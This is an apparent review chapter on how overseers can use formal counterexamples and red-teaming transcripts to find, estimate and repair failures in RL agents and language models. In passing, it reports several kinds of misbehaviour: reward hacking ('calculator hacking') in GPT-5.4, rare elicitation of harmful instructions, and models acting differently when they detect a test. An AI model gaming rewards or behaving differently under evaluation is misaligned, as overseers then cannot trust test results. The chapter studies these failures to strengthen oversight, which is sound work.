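In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, a video game in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens. The agents scored about equally well, but one couldn't see its own ship. Sixty people with no expertise in machine learning watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 explanations and guessed again.

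Each explanation paired an image from the game with a similar one in which the agent would have chosen a different action. For half the participants, a neural network generated the second image by changing the original as little as possible. The others saw the most similar real frame from a recording of 25 million frames.

| Second picture | Right before the explanations | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
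| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Real frame | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The generated pictures also helped people find the flaw. Nobody in that group could name it beforehand, and 60% could afterwards. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's generated pictures, which was a good clue. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in at least one the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. The drop from 19 to 14 could be due to chance.

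Before the second guess, participants also saw a chart of their own answers about what each agent seemed to notice, and some said the chart influenced them most. But both groups saw the chart, so it can't easily explain why one group did so much better.

Unlike a verifier's counterexample, these pictures involve no requirement and don't have to show anything going wrong. They may even show impossible situations, as when the network drew the player's submarine in two places at once in another game. A verifier's trace contains only steps that the model allows, but it doesn't show which parts of the screen the agent ignores. The participants also knew that one agent was faulty and only had to pick it out. Olson and colleagues chose this task partly because people in earlier work had sometimes done worse than guessing at predicting an agent's next action.

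### Showing people the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to help people choose between agents and decide when to trust one. Their method selects short clips from simulated runs. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the measure it uses to pick them:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A state is important if the agent expects a wrong action there to greatly reduce that reward.

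*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) used a similar measure with 60 people. Participants saw two policies for steering a car past slower traffic. The better policy crashed about once in 700 time steps. The worse one crashed about once in 640 and also failed in a few simple situations. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw random states, and a third watched a minute of driving. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in a series of new situations.

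Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. They also trusted the worse policy less, but that difference was not significant. They were less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, so the clips made them more trusting of the worse policy too.

What such a summary includes depends on the agent's own estimates, whereas a verifier works from the property and the model. If the delivery cart's policy wrongly rated the aisle and the corridor as equally good, the dock would have an importance of zero, and the summary would omit the choice that breaks the limit.

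An earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, with 72 people and the video game Pong, suggests that viewers can easily miss such a gap. People's trust in the policy didn't fall significantly when the critical states left out one kind of dangerous ball, but it fell sharply when one of the states showed the paddle making a wrong move. This result favours counterexamples, because a counterexample always shows a failure.

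A later test of critical states was less encouraging. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid. Participants watched ten runs, then chose which of three videos showed how the agent would behave when it started in a different room, where it usually failed. In a second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail.

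| Runs that people watched | Chose the right video | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Containing critical states | 15% | 64% |
| From varied starting points | 36% | 69% |
| Expected from guessing | 33% | 50% |

People who had seen the agent only in its home room did much worse than guessing on the first task. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeds, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. People who had seen runs from varied starting points did better, but only about as well as guessing. With ten people per group on this task, the exact percentages mean little. The groups did not differ significantly on the second task.

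A verifier's counterexample would correct the belief that the agent always succeeds, at least for the situations the model covers. But it contains only states that the policy can reach from the model's starting state, so it may not help once someone moves the cart's dock.

### Learning from wrong examples

Teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to correct it. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) used this method to teach people how two simulated robots behave, one of which delivers packages and loses points for driving through mud. All 39 participants watched the robots follow their best routes and then practised predicting new ones. One group only predicted, another also explained each prediction, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and drew the correct one.

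The groups did about equally well on a test immediately afterwards and on a second test a day or so later, which 30 people returned to take. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got worse, but these differences were far from significant. Even if the effect were real, it might come from writing explanations rather than from seeing wrong routes.

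The test was good because people had to draw the robot's whole route in an unfamiliar grid. But the wrong routes they were shown were common mistakes by earlier learners. The robot's policy was optimal and would never produce those routes, so they were not counterexamples, which show behaviour the policy can produce.

*ASQ-IT* (2023) is closer in form to a verifier. Users describe a behaviour as a query in temporal logic, and the tool returns clips of a trained driving agent behaving that way, so a query for a crash can return a clip of one. People with no training in logic could generally write and interpret queries, although some misunderstood or ignored the constraints on what the agent does during the clip. When asked what they would like to see, they mostly mentioned critical situations, such as obstacles and merging lanes.

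### Preventing a crash by hand

Correction is harder to study, because participants have to propose a change that someone can test. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) asked 60 people to propose changes to single runs of a learned driving policy, which had crashed in 247 of 1,000 simulated episodes. Participants first studied ten crashes with explanations. For half of the participants, each explanation named an earlier action that the car could have changed and gave an alternative that would have prevented the crash. The other half learned only which action to change. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations.

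| | Saw the alternative action | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Prevented the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

People who saw working repairs for ten crashes were no better at repairing the next nine. They did rate these explanations as more useful and detailed, and reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic describe this false confidence as worrying. No group studied the crashes without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the crashes themselves taught people anything. The participants weren't experts, and a developer who knows the policy might do better.

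In the only experiment that passes a verifier's counterexample to a person, the person acts in the situations it identifies and doesn't have to read it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018), a user steered a simulated robot that could see only the neighbouring squares of a grid. A program turned the user's choices into a policy, and a model checker computed the probability that this policy would reach the goal without a collision. If the probability was too low, the tool extracted a counterexample in the form of a set of critical states, put the user into those situations and gave the new choices extra weight.

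On a four-by-four grid, the probability of a safe arrival rose from 0.129 to 0.521, then to 0.721, and levelled off at 0.799. The user supplied the actions, and the verifier identified where they were needed. Carr and colleagues didn't compare this method with the same amount of extra practice in random situations, which might have helped as much. They also didn't test what the user had learned about the policy.

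### Leaving the repair to a program

Gajcin and Dusparic's program found a way to avoid 89% of the crashes, while their participants prevented fewer than one in five. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each test question had only one correct answer and the program could try out alternatives in the simulator while people had to imagine them. Still, it supports giving counterexamples to a program. A program doesn't need a short list of traces or a readable formula, and it can process two million traces that differ only in their numbers. Every repair it attempts can also be verified before anyone relies on that repair.

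The loop usually goes like this:

1. A verifier checks the policy against the property and stops if it holds.
2. If it fails, the verifier returns a counterexample.
3. A program looks for better actions in the states of the counterexample, or adds those states to the training data.
4. The program updates the policy and goes back to step 1.

In 2018, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* listed automatic repair of a verified policy as future work. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Improvement for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, have since proposed a form of such repair for models too large to solve. They solve a small version of the model exactly and learn a decision tree from the solution. In one example, where the model is a chain of blocks, they learn a tree with a single question from one block, and that tree is the best policy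 for any number of blocks.

When a larger model follows the small one's pattern less closely, the tree may send the agent round a loop or into a bad state. The program then simulates other actions near the failure, adds the better ones to the tree's training data and tests again. Azeem and colleagues describe this as ongoing work and report no repair rates. They also limit it to properties that must hold with probability 1, because a single trace can refute such a property but can't refute a probability limit like the cart's 0.1.

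*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) retrains the network instead. The tool first changes the rewards so that the agent learns to satisfy the property. Sometimes the verifier still finds a violation even though the agent rarely violated the property during training. The changed rewards have little effect in this case because the agent rarely meets the situation where they apply. The tool therefore generates a few counterexamples and adds them to the stored experience the agent learns from.

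A language model can also propose the repair. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, trained a policy for a cleaning robot that must manage its battery and avoid collisions. A model checker found the states in which the policy's action led directly to a violation. GPT-4 Turbo received each state and action, explained what had gone wrong and suggested another action. The researchers forced the policy to take the suggested actions and ran the model checker again. For comparison, they also tried switching to the policy's second-ranked action.

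| Failure | Original probability | Suggestions from a description in English | Suggestions from the model's code | Second-favourite action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |

The language model's clearest advantage was on the most common failure, running out of energy, but the robot still failed this way in about 40% of runs. With a description written for that failure, the rate fell to 26.5%, so the result depended a good deal on the prompt's wording. Gross and Spieker read the first 44 explanations of energy failures and judged about three-quarters of them correct. Stronger language models, such as the two that wrote policy networks for Gross in 2026, would probably do better.

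### Fixes that leave failures or create them

Two of the repairs in the table made things worse. Switching to the second-ranked action raised the risk of running out of energy from 0.603 to 0.660, and suggestions based on the model's code more than doubled the risk of idling wrongly.

Such side effects are possible because a robot that avoids one failure keeps going and can fail a few steps later. It may also enter states that the old policy never reached. COOL-MC leaves those states out when it builds the Markov chain, so nobody has checked what the policy does in them, and the network may have had little training there. The chain therefore has to be rebuilt after each repair, as Gross and Spieker did. They report each repair's effect only on the failure it was meant to prevent, so a change that saves energy could cause more collisions without their results showing it.

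Retraining a neural network on a handful of failures can also change its actions in states where it already acted correctly, because the network uses the same weights in every state. Forcing a new action in one state avoids this risk because it leaves the policy's choices in all other states unchanged.

A repair can also come too late in the run. Gross and Spieker's method changes only the last action before a violation, and if the robot should have gone to charge ten steps earlier, there may be no last action that prevents the violation. Gajcin and Dusparic's program looks further back, at the last five actions in the driving task, and avoided 89% of the crashes. Changing only one action, chosen by the best of the simpler methods they tried, avoided 53%.

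Even a change that succeeds in one run may fail in the next. When the other cars behaved differently, the program's alternatives for the driving task had an average reliability of 0.85, where 1 means they always avoid the crash. The second task was to water and harvest a tomato plant. For each plant that died, the program found an alternative that would have saved it, but these alternatives scored 0 for reliability when the weather varied.

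### Repairing the cart

The cart's policy has only one number to change. Let q be the probability that it takes the aisle. The equation for the crash probability d becomes

d = q(0.15 + 0.3d) + (1 − q) · 0.05

and solving it gives

d = (0.05 + 0.1q) / (1 − 0.3q).

At q = 0.6, this is the familiar 0.134. The limit of 0.1 holds if 0.05 + 0.1q is at most 0.1 − 0.03q, which means that q can be at most 5/13, or about 0.385. A program that has the model can find this value immediately. A person who works only from a counterexample can easily choose another:

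| What the person reads | What the person changes | New q | Actual crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dock, aisle, crash" | Bans the aisle | 0 | 0.05 |
| The two most probable crash traces, with a total of 0.11 | Lowers q until the total is 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.118 |
| The subsystem of dock, aisle and crash | Lowers q until the subsystem's crash probability is 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.127 |

The ban works, although it gives up more of the aisle than the limit requires. Each of the other changes removes the counterexample that prompted it, but the cart still fails. The two traces leave out the trips that return to the dock, and the subsystem leaves out the crashes in the corridor. These repairs are too narrow in the same way as the students' ban on self-loops.

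Longer traces can mislead too. Someone who reads "dock, aisle, dock, aisle, crash" might reasonably tell the cart to use the corridor whenever it has come back from the aisle. The crash probability would then be 0.6 × (0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05) + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.119.

Running the verifier again would expose every failed repair, whoever proposed it. This takes only a moment for the cart, but if a policy needs days of retraining, each wrong guess wastes days, and a program that uses the verifier to search for a repair has a clear advantage.

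### What the person still contributes

Someone has to tell the program what counts as a failure. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that a car that never moved wouldn't have crashed, but that this is useless advice. A program given only the cart's crash limit could likewise leave the cart at the dock forever. The language model that avoided the water in Frozen Lake by never crossing the ice had the same problem. A person who watched the repaired cart for a minute would notice the missing requirement, even though the verifier reports that the property holds.

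People may also prefer different repairs for the same failure. One passenger might want the car to slow down and another might want it to change lanes, so Gajcin and Dusparic's program offers a choice of alternatives, averaging 2.36 per crash.

Judging whether a repair is good enough is harder, and people's confidence is a poor guide. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people used explanations to work out which goal a Pac-Man agent was pursuing, and their average confidence was only very weakly correlated with their accuracy. An overseer who feels sure about a repair should therefore still have it verified. It would probably help to show the overseer the states where the new policy acts differently from the old one and the change in each failure probability, rather than only the original failure with a note that it no longer occurs.

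The overseer also has to accept what the repair costs. Suppose that a pass through the aisle takes one minute and a pass through the corridor takes three, whatever happens on the way. The average trip then takes (3 − 2q)/(1 − 0.3q) minutes:

| Policy | Crash probability | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| Original, q = 0.6 | 0.134 | 2.2 minutes |
| Just within the limit, q = 5/13 | 0.1 | 2.5 minutes |
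| Corridor only, q = 0 | 0.05 | 3 minutes |

A program that minimises trip time within the limit would choose the middle row. The person responsible for the warehouse might be glad to add half a minute to each trip to halve the number of crashes, and might then decide that the limit of 0.1 was too high.

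## What overseers may conclude from formal counterexamples and from red teaming

Every repair to the cart relied on the route table. If the aisle's real crash probability were 0.10 instead of 0.15, with the difference going to safe arrivals, the cart would crash on about 9.8% of its trips, which is already within its 10% limit. The counterexample would be correct for the model, but the company would be repairing a cart that didn't need repair.

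A red-teaming transcript can't mislead anyone in this way, because the failure happened in the system itself. But the transcript doesn't show whether the failure will happen again, or how often.

### Failures that exist only in the model

Verifiers often simplify a large model before checking it. The simplified model, called an abstraction, merges states into groups, and a group can do whatever any of its members can do. The abstraction therefore allows everything the original allows, and usually more. If the abstraction never breaks a safety requirement, neither does the original. But a counterexample found in the abstraction may be spurious, which means that the merging created the failure.

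Suppose the limit on the cart's crash probability is 0.15, and its policy meets that limit, with a crash probability of 0.134. A tool then merges the aisle and the corridor into one state called "route". From there the cart can behave as it would in either place, and the verifier has to use the worse case every time. The crash probability the verifier computes rises to 0.15/0.7, or about 0.214. The tool returns a counterexample in which the dock always leads to "route", and "route" leads to a crash with probability 0.15 and back to the dock with probability 0.3.

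The tool then checks whether the original model can do the same. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan require each state in the counterexample to have a counterpart among the original states that the tool merged into it, with transitions at least as probable. Only the aisle can match "route", because a crash is too unlikely from the corridor. The dock would then have to lead to the aisle with probability 1, but it does so with probability 0.6, so the match fails and the counterexample is spurious.

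Next, the tool splits the group that caused the mismatch and runs the verifier again. For the cart, one split restores the original model, and the limit holds. In a larger model, the loop continues until the abstraction meets the requirement or a counterexample passes the check. Every round needs a new counterexample, so the tool has to find them quickly. Finding the smallest one is again NP-complete, so Chadha and Viswanathan instead use one that stops being a counterexample if any state or transition is removed. A tool can find such a counterexample efficiently.

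This check compares one mathematical description with a more detailed one. If the detailed one has the wrong number for the aisle, the check won't reveal it.

A counterexample can also be correct for the real network and still not matter. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier takes the smallest box that contains the lists for many rewordings of one sentence, and checks whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The winning tool found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 cases, but each one is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

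Whether a network fails on a particular input can depend on rounding, since the same network can give slightly different outputs in different software. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the requirements by a small margin, so both tools could be marked right when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 the organisers ran the network themselves on each submitted input, which had to meet the specification exactly. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer didn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

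### Failures that may not recur

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a transcript is one of many that the same prompt could have produced. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt brings out a behaviour the elicitation probability. They found that a prompt a model refuses most of the time can occasionally produce useful instructions for something harmful. One transcript of a behaviour shows only that this probability is above zero. To learn whether it is 0.9 or 0.0001, an overseer must send the same prompt many more times.

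People may also dispute whether the transcript shows a failure, as they could with the models that reported wrongdoing. With a formal counterexample, most of that argument happens earlier, when someone writes the property.

### When nobody finds a failure

A completed verification covers every case in the model, including those that no tester would think of. Many methods, however, compute only rough bounds on a network's output, and return "unknown" if the bounds are too loose to settle the question. An overseer can conclude nothing from an "unknown" result or from a run that hits its time limit.

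The verifier may also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. When two tools disagreed, the organisers could test the counterexample, but they had no such test for a proof. On one benchmark, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties, while a lower-ranked tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to expose. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so there is reason to be cautious about its 200 reported proofs. Ladner and colleagues say that one long-term goal is to produce proofs that another program can check.

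Clean tests support a weaker conclusion, and its strength is easy to calculate. Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this is still at least 0.05 is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes about three million clean trials. But testing can be enough for a loose requirement. For example, only 29 clean trips would support the claim that a cart's crash probability is at most 0.1, without the need for a route table.

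The formula assumes that the trials are independent draws from the way people will use the system, and red teamers deliberately violate this assumption. An auditor who tries 3,000 variations of one trick learns very little about other tricks. Attackers don't choose prompts at random either. Someone who finds a prompt that works can keep sending it, and the failure rate then depends on how often they do.

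A change in use has a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of medical questions and on nothing else, and 1% of the test questions are medical. Its overall failure rate is 0.02%, so more than half the time, a test of 3,000 questions will find no failures. If a hospital then adopts the chatbot and 30% of the questions are medical, it fails on 0.6% of all questions, six times the 0.1% limit that the test seemed to establish.

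The 3/n limit on the failure rate covers only failures that the judge recognises. If the judge misses half of them, the limit rises to 6/n. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Estimating rare failures

Automated red teaming finds severe failures by moving away from ordinary prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it therefore doesn't show how likely those failures are with ordinary prompts. Researchers have tried several ways to measure rare behaviour without losing this information.

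OpenAI replays real conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model counts the misbehaviour in these replies, and after release the same judge measures the real rate. The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments.

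The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were usually more accurate where a rate had changed considerably.

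The study also shows that overseers can learn little from deliberately difficult prompts about how often a behaviour occurs. OpenAI keeps sets of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, results on these sets predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replayed conversations predicted it 92% of the time for the same kinds of behaviour.

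Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so OpenAI also tried forecasting from about 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection. Williams and colleagues report that these forecasts were weaker but still informative.

Jones and colleagues forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest. In their formula, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, and for 100,000 it is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about one in 60.

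Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to estimate the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help overseers decide where to look, but a factor of ten is a large error when deciding whether to release a model. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it has the same problem as the hospital example.

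Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They sample prompts from a fixed distribution, keep the fraction with the most severe responses, generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each of two stages and 30% of the final set reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.003. They needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. But a program assembled the prompts from word fragments, and the researchers say the results can be used to compare models but don't estimate rates in deployment.

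The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the replies instead. It uses the model's internal state during writing to allocate more samples to the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in the rare event. It gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

### How large a system each method can handle

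Network verification has become much faster since Reluplex. The original verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. The verification competition still uses these networks, and in 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions about them with a limit of about two minutes per question. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases. A tool that researchers had built in two months with Claude Code came second, solving 3,108 with no incorrect answers.

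The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The hardest networks to verify aren't always the largest. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties for two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models but have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers limited them to two or three layers because larger ones would be too difficult to verify.

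Memory is another obstacle to verification. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) needed almost 27 gigabytes to analyse a network with one very wide hidden layer. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory needed on each, but in a six-layer network this loosened the computed limits by hundreds of units. Splitting only the stored weights left the limits unchanged but reduced peak memory by less than 40%.

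*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every possible input. This is infeasible for a large language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification has to restrict the inputs to a set with enough structure to summarise.

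Red teaming can be used on the largest models, but it covers only a tiny part of their use. Before GPT-5.4's release data came in, Williams and colleagues set 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. Jones and colleagues say that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, and a behaviour at that rate would occur 30,000 times in a billion queries. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release.

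### The two kinds of evidence compared

| | Formal counterexample | Red-teaming transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A model of the policy and its surroundings, or a network on its own | The running system, often with simulated users and tools |
| Stated property | Always, usually as a formula | Sometimes, usually in English |
| Reproducibility | Anyone can recheck it against the model, though rounding matters in close cases | The record stays the same, but a new run may turn out differently |
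| Realism | Depends on the model; the failure may be spurious or never arise in use | The replies are real, but the situation may be contrived |
| Size | From five numbers to millions of traces; tools can often shrink it | One conversation, sometimes very long, and often hundreds per audit |
| What absence shows | No violation in the model, if the verification finished | A failure rate of at most about 3/n, if the trials were independent draws from real use; otherwise no limit on the rate |
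| Human effort | Mostly beforehand, to build the model and write the property | Mostly afterwards, to read transcripts and check the judge |

The formal method is the better choice for the cart because a company can measure how often carts crash in an aisle. Nobody can write a formal model of the shopping assistant, so its overseer has to rely on transcripts. If the overseer also needs a guarantee, that guarantee has to cover something simpler than the assistant's language.

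### Combining them

Tools for network verification already combine attack and proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, first searches for a failing input as an attacker would, and attempts a proof only if the search fails. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. On these benchmarks, a simple attack found most of the known failures, but ruling failures out took much more sophisticated methods.

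With language-model agents, researchers apply formal properties to real runs. An agent that handles refunds leaves a log of its actions, such as looking up an order or sending money, and this log is a trace. The rule "never send a refund before looking up the order" can be written as

G(refund → looked up)

where "looked up" becomes true once the agent has checked the order. A program can evaluate the formula on the log, and it will always give the same verdict on the same log.

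*AgentLTL* (2026) scores agents in this way, without a judge model, and identifies the part of the procedure that went wrong. In one of its examples, two runs of an agent that answers questions about code start from the same prompt and reach the same correct answer by different steps, so a judge that looked only at the answers couldn't tell them apart. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) also checks recorded runs against temporal logic formulas, some of which require a security condition to hold throughout the run.

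This removes much of the dispute over whether a transcript shows a failure, at least for rules about actions. It doesn't help with a reply that is cruel or misleading, because the log has no event for that. Someone also has to match each term in the formula to the right events, and a mistake can hide a violation. If every log passes, the overseer has only a set of clean trials, subject to the same 3/n limit and the same conditions.

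A stronger guarantee is possible if a program checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that every run its system marks as safely finished complies with the specification. The proof doesn't need to model the language model's behaviour, because the system enforces the specification on whatever the language model produces. But a run can also end in an error, and the theorem doesn't limit how often that happens, so an agent that never completed a refund would still satisfy it.

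Engineers can also verify the program around the language model. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a tool that represents an agent as a small state machine and leaves the language model's answers open. If the language model may answer anything, a proof covers every possible answer, but a counterexample may depend on an answer the real one would never give. This is the problem of spurious counterexamples again, but here engineers have no detailed model to check the counterexample against.

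Red teaming could replace that check. An engineer would put the language model in the situation from the counterexample and see whether it gives the answer that leads to the failure. If it does, the failure is real. If 1,000 independent attempts don't produce the answer, the failure may still be real, because the model could give that answer up to 0.3% of the time.
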